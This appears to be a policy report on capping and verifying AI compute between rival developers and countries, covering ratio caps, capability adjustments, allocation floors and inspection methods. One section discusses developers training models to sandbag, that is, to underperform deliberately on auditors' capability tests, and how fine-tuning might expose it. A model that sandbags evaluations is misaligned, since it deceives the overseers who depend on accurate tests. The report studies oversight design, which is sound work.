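If the cap counts chips by ownership, developer A could also get around it by transferring 300,000 chips to a new laboratory and keeping 49% of the laboratory's shares. A rule that includes only majority-owned companies would count none of these chips, and a rule based on share of ownership would count 147,000. All 300,000 should count if A's engineers can use the chips or receive the laboratory's research.

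Mergers can change both the reference total and A's own total. If a cloud company with 4,000,000 H100-equivalents bought B, and the cap counted the whole group's chips, A's ceiling would jump from 1,000,000 to 9,000,000, even though most of the added chips might still serve the cloud company's customers. If A bought B, there would be no rival left to compare it with. After a merger, the parties could freeze the old ceiling until auditors had determined which chips the combined developer used.

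### A ratio between countries

If A and B are countries, each total includes everything from chatbots to the systems that choose advertisements. The five developers with the most compute, all American, probably used less than half of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The rest probably went to smaller developers, open models, recommendation systems, and AI for fields such as biology and robotics. OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world total.

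The ratio of two countries' total compute is a poor guide to the ratio between their largest projects. The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%, a ratio of 5 to 1. In its scenario, China puts two-thirds of its share into a single project, which gives that project 10% of the world's compute. The leading American project has 15% to 20%, so it has only 1.5 to 2 times as much as the Chinese project.

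The country with less compute could even have the largest single project. Suppose country A has 12 million H100-equivalents and country B has 6 million, which satisfies a 2-to-1 cap. If A's largest developer has 1.7 million, as OpenAI does, and B puts half its compute into one project, that project has nearly 1.8 times as much compute as A's largest developer.

If two companies agree to a cap, their governments could still set up a third developer outside it. The parties would need to cap whichever projects they fear most. A cap on a country's total compute doesn't limit how much of it one developer can use, so a national agreement might also need a limit on the largest developer.

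A chip's nationality can also be ambiguous. If a Chinese developer rents a chip in Malaysia from the American company that owns it, the chip is Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by use. If the cap is meant to limit AI development, the chip should count as Chinese.

### Which uses must count

With A and B as companies again, the cap's definition must also specify which work it covers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that there is no agreed standard for measuring even training compute. Estimates usually include only the final pre-training run, not the tests before it or the fine-tuning afterwards. The EU's AI Act instead counts all compute used for work meant to make a model more capable before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data.

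Suppose A spends 4% of its yearly compute on the final pre-training run of its main model, 3% on later training, 3% on generating data, 50% on experiments and 40% on serving customers.

| What the cap covers | Share of A's compute that counts |
|---|---|
| The final pre-training run | 4% |
| All compute that goes into the released model | 10% |
| All research and development | 60% |
| Every use | 100% |

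If a cap halved A's pre-training run, A would only have to move 2% of its compute to something else. It could run more experiments, extend reinforcement learning, or use more compute to produce each answer.

Developers already shift compute in this way without a cap. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-5, though more capable, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. Under a limit on training runs, OpenAI would have appeared to be slowing down. Better algorithms and more reinforcement learning presumably explain much of the difference, so the finding doesn't mean OpenAI used less compute overall.

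A limit on each training run also depends on where one run ends and the next begins. A could stop halfway, save the model and call the second half a new project. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have treated a model as new if a developer fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That made sense for deciding which models needed safety checks, but a compute cap should still count the operations from a model's earlier runs. Otherwise, A could reset its count by renaming the model.

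A cap that covers every use of compute avoids these disputes. It also makes A choose between serving customers and doing research, and customers pay more if A raises its prices. Exempting the compute that serves customers would avoid this, but A could switch those chips to training overnight.

### When the ratio should change

Even a complete count of chips does not measure improvements in algorithms. The parties could review the compute ratio on fixed dates, or adjust it whenever measured capabilities no longer match it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* similarly recommends a way to update compute thresholds as technology changes.

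Developers can't change their chip budgets quickly. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* explains that expanding compute further now requires new data centres and more chip factories, which take several years to build. If a review every six months could halve A's ceiling, A might not risk building at all. Annual reviews that change only how much compute A may add would be easier to plan for, but A would keep any advantage it already had.

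The voting rule may matter more than the schedule. If both companies have to approve a change, the one that would lose chips can block it. An automatic change that takes effect unless both object would prevent this, but it requires a formula that both trust in advance.

The AI Futures Project suggests adjusting its proposed limits using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) or something like it. Cunningham and colleagues use estimates in which a model's ECI score rises by about 4.5 points each time effective compute doubles (about 6.5 points per unit of its natural logarithm). If A has twice B's compute and equally good methods, A's best model should score about 4.5 points higher.

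Suppose it scores 8 points higher. The gap implies an effective ratio of e^(8 ÷ 6.5), or 3.4 to 1. To bring the effective ratio back to 2 to 1, the parties would set

new compute ratio = target ratio × current compute ratio ÷ e^(gap ÷ 6.5)

If the target and the current ratio are both 2, the result is about 1.17. The next table shows what happens if the tests are wrong by two points either way, with B still at 500,000 H100-equivalents.

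| Measured gap | Implied effective ratio | New compute ratio | A's new ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 2.5 to 1 | 1.59 to 1 | about 795,000 |
| 8 points | 3.4 to 1 | 1.17 to 1 | about 584,000 |
| 10 points | 4.7 to 1 | 0.86 to 1 | about 429,000 |

An error of two points could decide whether A keeps most of its chips or has to hold fewer than B. The conversion from points to compute is also uncertain, as Ho and colleagues' differing Llama results showed. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) offers more encouraging evidence for another measure, time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people. The study found roughly the same relation between training compute and time horizon within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, even though their methods differed, but two families of open models are a weak basis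 for confiscating chips.

The parties could ignore small gaps, require two consecutive reviews to agree, and correct only part of the difference each time. These precautions would make the formula less erratic but slower to respond to a real breakthrough.

Another option is to let A keep its chips but restrict how it uses them. The Institute for Progress proposes an "if-then" version of pacing that sets thresholds for risky kinds of automated AI research. If a developer crossed a threshold, policy would encourage it to move compute and staff to other work, such as inference and new applications.

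### The penalty for being efficient

Suppose A doubles its efficiency under the formula. Its lead in capability grows to 9 points, the permitted ratio drops to 1 to 1, and A has to give up 500,000 H100-equivalents. Its effective compute is then the same as before. A saves on electricity and hardware but has spent money on research that didn't put it further ahead of B. A would have good reason to keep the method secret from the auditors or to work on abilities that the tests don't measure.

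The formula would also reward A for B's work. If B doubled its efficiency, the two models would be level and A's ceiling would rise to 2,000,000. A rule that could only tighten A's limit would remove this reward. But A could not then recover chips it had lost because of a bad measurement, so the parties might let reviews restore the original ratio but not exceed it.

Penalising efficiency has wider drawbacks, because better methods also save energy and make AI cheaper for customers. The penalty probably wouldn't apply to gains that only make existing models cheaper to run, since these don't raise a model's score, but it would apply to gains that also raise the score. The parties could preserve more of the benefit by letting A keep its ratio if it shared the new method with B, although the method would then no longer be A's secret.

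### Tests that developers want to fail

Companies usually want high scores because they advertise them. Under a capability adjustment, A would want a low score on the auditors' tests to keep its chips. B might want a low score too, because a larger gap would lower A's ceiling. If both hid the same amount of ability, the measured gap would not change.

The AI Futures Project recognises that, under its own proposal, a company might train its models to perform badly when auditors test their ability to do AI research, a practice known as sandbagging. The group thinks auditors could probably detect this by fine-tuning a model on research tasks. A model that already has the ability should perform well after a little training, while one that lacks it should improve more slowly. AI auditors could also search the company's research for signs that someone had trained the model to underperform.

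Some test questions would have to stay private so that developers couldn't prepare for them. The auditors would also need access to the best internal models as well as the public ones. Otherwise, A could delay a release until after the review. Public products provide a partial check, because customers would notice if a model did much better at work than in the auditors' tests, but customers wouldn't see a model that A uses only for its own research.

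No test can fully close the gap between what a model can do and what its developer gets it to do. A developer might honestly report a mediocre score and later find a prompting method that raises it. If an agreement punished every such jump as sandbagging, developers would be afraid to improve their testing.

### Floors on how developers use their chips

Under the AI Futures Project's floors, each developer must use at least 70% of its chips for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, but there is no limit on how many chips it holds. This leaves at most 5% for making models more capable, which is 50,000 H100-equivalents for A and 25,000 for B. A still has twice as much compute for this research as B, but both have much less than they would without the floors.

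Companies would have to publish the safety research, so auditors would not have to decide what counts as safety work. They would mainly check that a company had published its results and code. A company that used the 25% for capability research would pay for the work and then have to share it with its competitors.

The rule could make safety research less useful, because a company may not want to use its real models and code in experiments it has to publish. The group would allow exceptions, for example for code that reveals a model's architecture, and let researchers appeal to auditors for others. It would start with a safety floor of about 5%, low enough that companies would do little harm if they used it all for capabilities, and raise the floor as the rules improved.

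To model the effects, the AI Futures Project assumes that published safety work advances capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, giving capability research the equivalent of 10% of compute. Capability research takes 64% of a company's compute in Larsen and Dean's illustrative breakdown, so the floors would reduce its effective compute 6.4-fold.

*How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* simulates a cut like this using the AI Futures Model, the group's forecasting model. It cuts the compute for experiments, automated researchers and final training runs tenfold, and compares the result with a developer whose compute and staff stay fixed at their earlier level. In the median result, AI takes about 6 times as long to get from one capability milestone to the next, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8.

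The slowdown is less than tenfold because research effort falls by a smaller factor than compute. But the developer also needs better algorithms to make up for its smaller training runs, and each further improvement is harder to find. For a cut by a factor of X, the simplified model implies

slowdown = (q × X^β)^(1 ÷ (1 + β))

where q is the factor by which research effort falls and β measures how quickly improvements get harder. A tenfold cut with q = 3.6 and β = 1 gives √36, or 6. These values of q and β are illustrative. If the same relation held for smaller cuts, the 6.4-fold cut from the floors would lower research effort about 2.8-fold and slow progress a little over fourfold. Without the spillover from safety research, the cut would be 12.8-fold and the slowdown about sevenfold. The result therefore depends heavily on how much published safety work helps capabilities, which nobody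 has measured.

The remaining 5% is also very sensitive to auditing mistakes. If A used another 5% of its compute for capability research but reported it as customer service, it would double its compute for that research. A company that abandoned the floors could return most of its chips to research at once, since it would still have them all. To discourage this in international agreements, the AI Futures Project has proposed what it calls mutually assured compute destruction.

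The group has reservations about constant shares. It finds that most of the delay they produce comes while AI is still relatively weak, and it would rather slow progress later, when the risks are greater and the systems could help more with safety. Under another of its options, companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. That would slow progress less at first and more once AI became highly capable.

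### MIRI's absolute limits and research ban

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, want to stop the development of superintelligence altogether, so they don't try to preserve anyone's lead. Their draft agreement between countries limits the compute in each training run:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance approval, monitoring and approved methods only |
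| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of existing models, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

Existing models have a separate limit because developers have already trained dozens of them above 10²⁴ FLOP and released the weights of many. An international technical body could grant exceptions, for instance for medical technology.

If A and B signed such an agreement, how many chips each had would hardly matter for training. At the speed assumed earlier, A could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 42 minutes and B in 83. A's extra chips would still let it serve more customers with existing models.

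MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but a developer learns what a model can do only after training it, and by then it might be too late. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, so MIRI chose a limit below the compute used to train the leading models of 2025. DeepSeek's R1 took about four times that limit. A commenter on MIRI's explanation noted that the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk is 10²⁵ FLOP and California's for frontier models is 10²⁶. Those laws add duties for developers whose models exceed the thresholds, while MIRI would ban training above its limit.

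Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so few hobbyists would cross either threshold by accident. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, they would take about 18 days and five years.

Better algorithms would weaken these limits, as they would any absolute cap. If methods became three times as efficient every year, monitors would have to cut the minimum cluster size they watch by two-thirds each year to keep the same control. The 16-chip threshold would then fall below a single H100 within three years. Progress can also come in jumps, and a completely different approach to AI might need far less compute.

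Scher and colleagues would ban research that advances frontier AI or makes the agreement harder to verify. Monitored training runs could use only methods on an approved list, such as those that existed before the agreement, so a new method would reveal that someone had broken the ban. Their definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes prompting and other techniques that leave a model's weights unchanged, so better ways of using existing models might remain a legal route to more capability.

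They admit that restricting research is usually a bad idea and that their plan would give up useful AI and America's lead, but they argue that the risk of human extinction justifies the plan. Someone who thinks that risk is much lower, or that AI will help solve the safety problem, would probably disagree. Another commenter said that if superintelligence took only 10²⁰ FLOP, about 27 hours on one H100, enforcing a low enough limit would be impractical.

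A ratio cap could include an emergency procedure like the agreement's. The head of the agreement's technical body can change a FLOP threshold or the boundary of banned research immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change expires after 30 days unless the governing council, where the United States and China each have a veto, approves it.

| | Relative cap | Allocation floors | MIRI's limits |
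|---|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | A's chips relative to B's | Each company's research share | Each training run, and research |
| Both companies triple their chips | Both still comply | Research compute triples | The limit on each run stays the same |
| A doubles its efficiency | A's effective lead doubles | A's effective lead doubles | A has probably broken the research ban |
| Hardest thing to judge | Whose chips they are | What each chip is doing | Which research people are doing |

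A relative cap is the only one of these that stops A from pulling further ahead in chips. On its own, it slows neither company, so companies that also want a slower pace could add the floors to the ratio.

### A model definition for A and B

The following definition applies to two companies. Every use of compute counts toward the cap. The ratio starts at 2 to 1 and can only be lowered, and only if evidence of a larger lead persists. Military quotas and the treatment of purchased data would need separate clauses.

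| Clause | Gap it closes |
|---|---|
| A may hold at most twice B's H100-equivalents and at most twice B's AI-chip memory. One published table of chip values applies to both. | Favourable number formats, and chips with low speed but a lot of memory |
| Each chip counts for the company that can direct its work, including reserved and idle chips. The limit applies every month. | Cloud rental and short bursts of training |
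| Cloud inference counts for the developer if it shares the revenue. | Moving customers to a partner's chips to free the developer's own |
| An affiliate's chips count in full if the developer can use them or receives the affiliate's research. | Laboratories just below majority ownership |
| A merger doesn't raise any ceiling until auditors have identified the chips the combined developer uses. | Sudden increases in the reference total |
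| Training, experiments, data generation and inference all count. | Moving work out of the training run |
| Broken chips count until an inspector confirms their destruction, as in Scher and colleagues' draft. | Working chips that a company has declared broken |
| Auditors test each company's best models once a year, including internal ones. If A's lead is more than 3 points above the expected 4.5 at two reviews in a row, A may add no chips until it falls back, unless both companies agree otherwise. | Lasting gains from algorithms, and a veto by the company that would lose |
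| Auditors may fine-tune the models they test. If a company has trained a model to underperform, the review uses the corrected score and that company may add no chips for a year. | Deliberate underperformance by either company |

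## Verifying compute totals and noticing a shift of effort

A relative cap depends on two counts, and an error in either one changes the ratio. A and B are rival countries here, since companies under one government have an easier problem. Suppose inspectors measure A's compute at twice B's, and they know A's total to within 5% but B's only to within 30%. The true ratio could be as low as

2 × 0.95 ÷ 1.30 ≈ 1.5

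or as high as

2 × 1.05 ÷ 0.70 = 3.0

An absolute cap on A would avoid this problem, because A's compliance would depend only on A's own chips. Under a ratio, most of the uncertainty comes from the country with the poorer records, so counting the other country's chips more carefully hardly helps.

| Error in A's total | Error in B's total | True ratio if the measured ratio is 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
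| 5% | 30% | 1.5 to 3.0 |
| 1% | 30% | 1.5 to 2.9 |
| 5% | 10% | 1.7 to 2.3 |
| 5% | 5% | 1.8 to 2.2 |

The agreement also has to settle who bears the uncertainty in the measurements. Suppose B's measured total is 500,000 H100-equivalents, again with a 30% error. If the parties want to be certain that the true ratio never exceeds 2, A may hold only about 667,000. If A has to give up chips only when a violation is certain, it may hold about 1,370,000, roughly twice as many on the same evidence.

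Both counts must also refer to the same date. If both countries triple their compute every year, each total grows by a factor of 1.7 (√3) in six months. Comparing A's chips in June with B's in the previous December would make a true ratio of 2 to 1 look like 3.5 to 1.

### How little outsiders know about China's total

In 2025 American officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 AI chips that year, while a competing estimate put its output at about 800,000. If all the chips were 910Cs, the two estimates differ by roughly 450,000 H100-equivalents. Suppose China had 1.4 million H100-equivalents from other sources and the United States had 20 million. The American lead would be about 13 to 1 on the low estimate and 10 to 1 on the high one. Under Moolenaar's 10% limit, American companies could sell China another 450,000 H100-equivalents if the low estimate were right,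 and none if the high one were.

Smuggling makes the total still less certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. On Epoch AI's figures, China had roughly 1.2 million from legal imports and its own factories, so its total could be from about 1.5 to 2.8 million.

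Epoch AI reached its estimate in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on the way to legitimate buyers, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It also estimated how many dealers sell smuggled chips inside China and how many each sells. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000, which are fairly close, although both probably count some of the same chips. The largest unknown is the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI puts between 10% and 80%.

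Other researchers have produced similar numbers with similarly wide ranges. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, puts the figure for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter, estimated 378,000 chips for 2024 and 2025 together, while Epoch AI estimated 466,000, 23% more. The gap widens to 47% in H100-equivalents because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips were recent models. Inspectors therefore need to know which chips a country has as well as how many.

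The choice of number format adds to the uncertainty. The Institute for Progress estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 as China. The ratio depends on whether the calculation uses 4-bit or 8-bit speeds for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. An agreed table for converting between formats would remove this uncertainty without inspections.

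CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* says American controls have to hold back both smuggling and production by Huawei and its manufacturing partner SMIC. It predicts that the controls will at best slow them. Smuggling and Huawei-SMIC production are also the parts of China's compute total that Americans know least about.

### From the factory to the computation

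The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as one party's ability to attest to another's actions, and includes the size of a party's computing resources among the things to verify. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say inspectors have to confirm both that a country's reports about its compute are true and that they are complete.

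For a cap on chips held, it matters most that each party's list of chips is complete. Either party gains by leaving chips off its list, and B also benefits because a lower total for B lowers A's ceiling. If both countries omitted 10% of their chips, the measured ratio would still be correct, but neither could rely on the other to cheat by the same amount.

The table lists the checks in their usual order. Verifying a cap on holdings mainly requires the first three. The others become necessary if the agreement also limits what the chips may be used for, or if the parties want to see how that use is changing.

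| Check | What it can establish | What it exposes | Available today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | How many chips left the factories and who bought them | Customers, orders and manufacturing capacity | Companies have records, but rival states share no register |
| Declarations | What each country claims to hold, and where | Locations and capacity | Yes, if governments agree |
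| Site inspection | Whether a site's chips match its declaration | Layout, suppliers and nearby activities | Yes, with access |
| Power and network monitoring | Whether a site's activity is plausible for its declared chips and work | Work schedules, outages and bottlenecks | Basic measurements, but few tools that could withstand a hostile state |
| Workload checks | Whether the chips ran the declared programs | Possibly code, data and model weights | Mostly prototypes and proposals |

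#### Production and sales records

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the earlier report by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, advises governments to track chips and their supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres. Scher and Thiergart argue that secret sites may be hard to find, while the chips come from only a few companies.

Inspectors can compare a country's production and imports with its declared stock:

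unexplained chips = made + imported − exported − destroyed − declared

If B made 300,000 chips, imported 500,000, exported 50,000 and destroyed 20,000, it should have 730,000. A declaration of 700,000 leaves 30,000 unaccounted for. Some may be in transit or in a warehouse, and others may reflect mistakes in old records.

A similar comparison has already revealed a gap. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The reports suggest that the missing 50,000 may have gone to China, but nobody has proved this in court. A seller's records can reveal a discrepancy, but they don't necessarily show where the chips went.

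The method works best when an independent party can see every factory's output. The United States can examine Nvidia's sales, but would need Chinese consent to audit Huawei and SMIC. Sales controls are also much less effective once chips enter China. The required laboratory tests on H200s, which also let the United States collect a 25% tariff, take place before the chips get there. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) argues that the controls will depend more on whether anyone can credibly audit the chips after they arrive.

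#### Declarations and site inspections

A declaration lists the chips at each site, preferably by serial number. It proves nothing on its own, but it gives inspectors a claim to test. Inspectors couldn't compile the list from public sources. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) collected public data on more than 500 systems worldwide and estimated that these were only 10% to 20% of all AI supercomputers.

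Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could start immediately if governments allowed them. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that the chips stayed there. They wouldn't have to examine every chip. If 2% of the serial numbers are wrong, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them:

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

If only 0.2% are wrong, the same sample has a 26% chance, and inspectors would need about 1,500 chips to reach 95%.

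Inspectors can confirm that declared chips exist by choosing serial numbers from the declaration and finding the matching chips in the building. But the main worry under a ratio cap is chips missing from the declaration, so inspectors also have to pick chips in the building, or serial numbers in the manufacturer's sales records, and check that the declaration includes them. Neither method finds a chip that came from an unreported factory and sits at an unreported site. To find those, inspectors depend on intelligence agencies, unusual purchases of power equipment, and whistleblowers.

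New hardware could replace some inspection visits by showing roughly where a chip is. The chip could sign messages with a private key, a secret number stored inside it, and exchange them with servers at known places. A signal travels at most 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replies within two thousandths of a second can't be more than 300 kilometres away. A country might prefer revealing this rough location to admitting inspectors. Scher and Thiergart warn that chips probably need better protection first, because anyone who extracted the key could use it to fake the chip's location.

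#### Power, networks and workloads

Power readings can indicate whether a site runs roughly as many chips as it declares, but they can miss idle chips. They are more useful for accounting for chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). Inspectors add up the declared work, check samples of it, and determine whether the remaining chip-hours would be enough for a violation.

Even a small share of unverified compute can be large in absolute terms. A's 1,000,000 H100-equivalents provide 720 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 98% of them, the remaining 14.4 million would allow about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the speed assumed earlier, five times the estimate for training DeepSeek's R1. A 2% gap would hardly affect a ratio of chips held, but under an agreement that restricted training, it could be enough to train a whole model undetected.

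Limits on network connections could make such a model harder to train. Scher and Thiergart suggest, for example, grouping 128 chips that can exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside. If each group could send 10 megabytes a second, it could send 2.5 million tokens of text a second at 4 bytes per token. But sending one set of updates for a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take about 28 hours, and ordinary training needs such exchanges constantly. Training methods that communicate less would weaken the limit. Customers who use AI for video might need faster connections than those who use it for text.

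Inspectors could check more closely by rerunning part of the declared work and comparing the results. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes putting devices on every wire into and out of a data centre to compute hashes, which are short codes that change if anyone alters the underlying data. An auditor could later choose some hashes and ask for the original data to be sent to a secure facility for checking. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* similarly separates recording evidence from evaluating it and uses random samples to keep the cost low.

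Sampling by chip-hour would catch large violations more reliably than sampling by job, because one training run can use as much compute as millions of customer requests. If secret training takes 1% of a site's chip-hours, 300 random samples have a 95% chance of including some of it. Inspectors would still have to recognise the sampled work as training.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a version of the same proposal, says that checking only broad totals, such as the share of compute used for training, would probably not be enough to prevent covert development. That is a serious objection to an agreement that bans certain training runs, but a plain ratio cap bans none, so a reliable total is enough to verify it. However, because inspectors would check only totals, they could certify full compliance while A moved all its spare effort into algorithms.

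### Years of preparation

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, rates several kinds of agreement by whether states could verify them today and after five years of serious effort. It judges that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations today but could after those five years. States would need purpose-built monitoring devices in the data centres and at least one data centre that both sides had checked and could trust with confidential computations.

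They reached that answer under the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that developers can train across many small sites with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, and that militaries and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that an agreement might have to cover. Rules on AI-enabled weapons did much worse, moving only from "very limited" to "limited".

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification that could each provide separate evidence of compliance:

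1. Security features inside AI chips.
2. Devices that record data passing between chips.
3. Sensors that measure power use and other physical signals.
4. Whistleblower programmes.
5. Interviews with staff.
6. National intelligence.

Some chips already have the security features, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the first three layers until researchers make substantial progress. The last three need no new technology and governments could set them up soonest, but it is harder to predict how well they would work.

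Several mediocre layers can be effective together. If each has an independent 40% chance of detecting a violation, the chance that at least one of the six succeeds is

1 − 0.6⁶ ≈ 95%

At 20% each, it falls to 74%. Real layers would probably fail together more often than this calculation assumes. Devices from the same supplier could share a flaw, and a state that frightens potential whistleblowers will also frighten interviewees.

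Scher and Thiergart likewise expect most of the mechanisms in their report to need years of research, but they argue that greater access can often replace missing technology. One design for a secure processor beside each AI chip could probably be ready for existing chips in under two years. Until then, a country that wanted a workload check might have to let foreigners read some of its code.

### Plan A's 98.5%

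The AI Futures Project gives the most optimistic public estimate of how much compute two rivals could trace. In its *Plan A* scenario, the United States and China jointly supervise chip factories, locate existing chips, and move nearly all of them to data centres that both countries can audit. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, reports an estimate that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. The largest data centres are hard to hide, and the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would reveal most of the other chips.

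The group assumes that both governments cooperate at the factories, though each may be doing all it can to hide chips elsewhere. It also expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years to develop. The group calculates that a country that hid the remaining 1.5% and used it for the most dangerous military AI possible would still take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Timewell reports that *Plan A* appeared on 9 July 2026 and that corrections continued until at least 23 September, so later versions may give different figures.

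The effect of the missing 1.5% on a ratio depends on whose chips are missing. If A's declared chips are 98.5% of its true stock, an apparent 2-to-1 lead for A is really 2.03 to 1. The effect is larger if the 1.5% is a share of the whole world's compute and all of it belongs to China. Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply a world total of about 22 million H100-equivalents and a Chinese total of about 2 million, so the missing chips would number about 330,000, or a sixth of China's stock. If the United States had 20 million H100-equivalents and China had declared only 2 million, the apparent 10-to-1 lead would really be about 8.6 to 1.

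The smuggling estimate suggests that about 3% of the world's compute had reached China through channels that export officials failed to stop. To reach 98.5%, the two governments would have to find many of those chips, which their owners have had good reason to hide. China's cooperation would make this easier, since its government could offer an amnesty to companies that declared smuggled chips.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects to calling the scheme "trustless" because the countries would still have to trust the first declarations, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the rules of evidence. They would also have to trust each other not to use inspections for spying. He notes that, by the project's own assessment, core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is not on track. He also doubts that other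 countries with chips, factories or data centres would join as easily as the scenario assumes.

Friedman argues more broadly that verification can't make either country want the deal. The AI Futures Project partly agrees. According to Friedman, its members give *Plan A* a 3% to 15% chance of happening and estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. The project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

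The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that *Plan A* explains how the United States and China would watch each other's compute but gives no procedure for settling disagreements. That gap would matter for a cap set as a ratio. If American inspectors put China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents and China declared 1.5 million, the two countries would need an agreed way to choose a number. One of the scenario's contributors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. The contributor also argued that transparency followed by case-by-case bargaining would still improve on the present situation.

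The essay's other objection is about privacy. As it describes the plan, governments could read most of the text that passes through AI systems, because they would monitor inference to check that nobody was secretly training models. Only a small amount of compute would be fully exempt from data retention. The contributor answered that the plan would still work if much more compute were exempt. A simple ratio cap requires much less surveillance, since inspectors can count chips without reading customers' prompts.

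### Why better methods leave so little trace

Like Sastry and colleagues, Harack and colleagues consider compute easier to control than data or algorithms because it is physical. A better training method may take up only a few lines of code.

Hardware monitors are little help in noticing a shift of effort into better methods. Suppose A's new method gets three times as much capability from 10²⁴ FLOP. The run uses the same chips for the same time, and the power meter reads about the same as it would have with the old method. An auditor who reruns the program can confirm that it matches A's declaration, but will see that the method is new only if they know enough about the field.

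Data leaves slightly more evidence, because companies pay for much of it and store large files. But an auditor can tell little about a dataset's value from its size. The auditor might see that a developer bought 4 billion tokens without knowing whether the tokens came from a rival's best model or from ordinary web pages.

Inspectors would therefore have to look for indirect signs that effort is moving into uncapped inputs. They could record each developer's habits for a year or two before the cap and then watch for changes.

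| Sign of a shift | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|
| Models score higher than their compute predicts | The developer tuned them to the tests |
| Research staff or salaries grow much faster than compute | Competitors are trying to hire the same people |
| Spending on outside data rises sharply | The developer is entering a new market |
| Experiments take a larger share of chip-hours | A major release has just ended |
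| Exempt military clusters grow while civilian ones stand still | The armed forces really need them |

Some forms of substitution would be easier to detect than others. The earlier estimates implied that a company needs about 2% more research labour for each 1% cut in compute, so a developer that made up for a 10% cut by hiring would need more than 20% extra labour. Payroll records should show that increase, but they would not reveal whether existing staff had made up for the cut with a very good idea.

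Several signs together would be more convincing than one, but they would show only that a developer had become more efficient, which a plain ratio cap allows. Inspectors could act on this information only if the agreement also included a separate duty to disclose large gains or a formula for adjusting the ratio. Otherwise, B would learn that it was falling behind and have no remedy under the agreement.

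### Auditors, interviews and whistleblowers

The people who invent and use a new method are the best source of information about it. An auditor who works inside a company can attend research meetings, read internal reports and ask why an experiment used half as much compute as the last one. This is far more informative than a power reading, but it also gives the auditor the company's most valuable secrets, which they would take with them if they later joined a competitor.

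Verification could start with the evaluators that Amodei wants inside each company and the external auditor in the White House accord, though both are meant to check safety and internal controls, not compute totals. Neither arrangement has existed long enough to show whether a few outsiders among thousands of employees would notice an efficiency gain, especially one the company wanted to hide.

To monitor a ratio, evaluators would need access to purchase records and to the software that assigns jobs to chips, along with the right to choose which employees they speak to. Rotating the evaluators regularly would make them less likely to become too friendly with the company, but more people would learn its secrets.

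Inspectors have long used interviews, which are cheap. They can ask several engineers separately about the same experiment and compare their answers. Baker and colleagues caution that the result depends on how well people can lie, and that better lie detection might help but could be abused. An engineer may also give a wrong answer because the company told each team only what that team needed to know.

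Whistleblower programmes benefit from large numbers. If each person who knows about a violation has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a year, the chance that somebody reports it is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

where n is the number of people who know. For 200 people, that is 87%. For 20 it is 18%, and for 5 it is 5%. A secret data centre needs builders, electricians, network engineers and managers, so it would be hard to keep quiet. A small research team could keep a new algorithm to itself for much longer. The independence assumption is generous, because a state running a secret project would choose loyal people and punish those who talked.

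A programme also has to define what is worth reporting. A better algorithm breaks no rule under a plain cap, so an employee who revealed one would only be leaking a trade secret. If the agreement required developers to disclose large algorithmic gains, the law could protect employees who confidentially told the auditors that such a gain existed, but not those who published the method.

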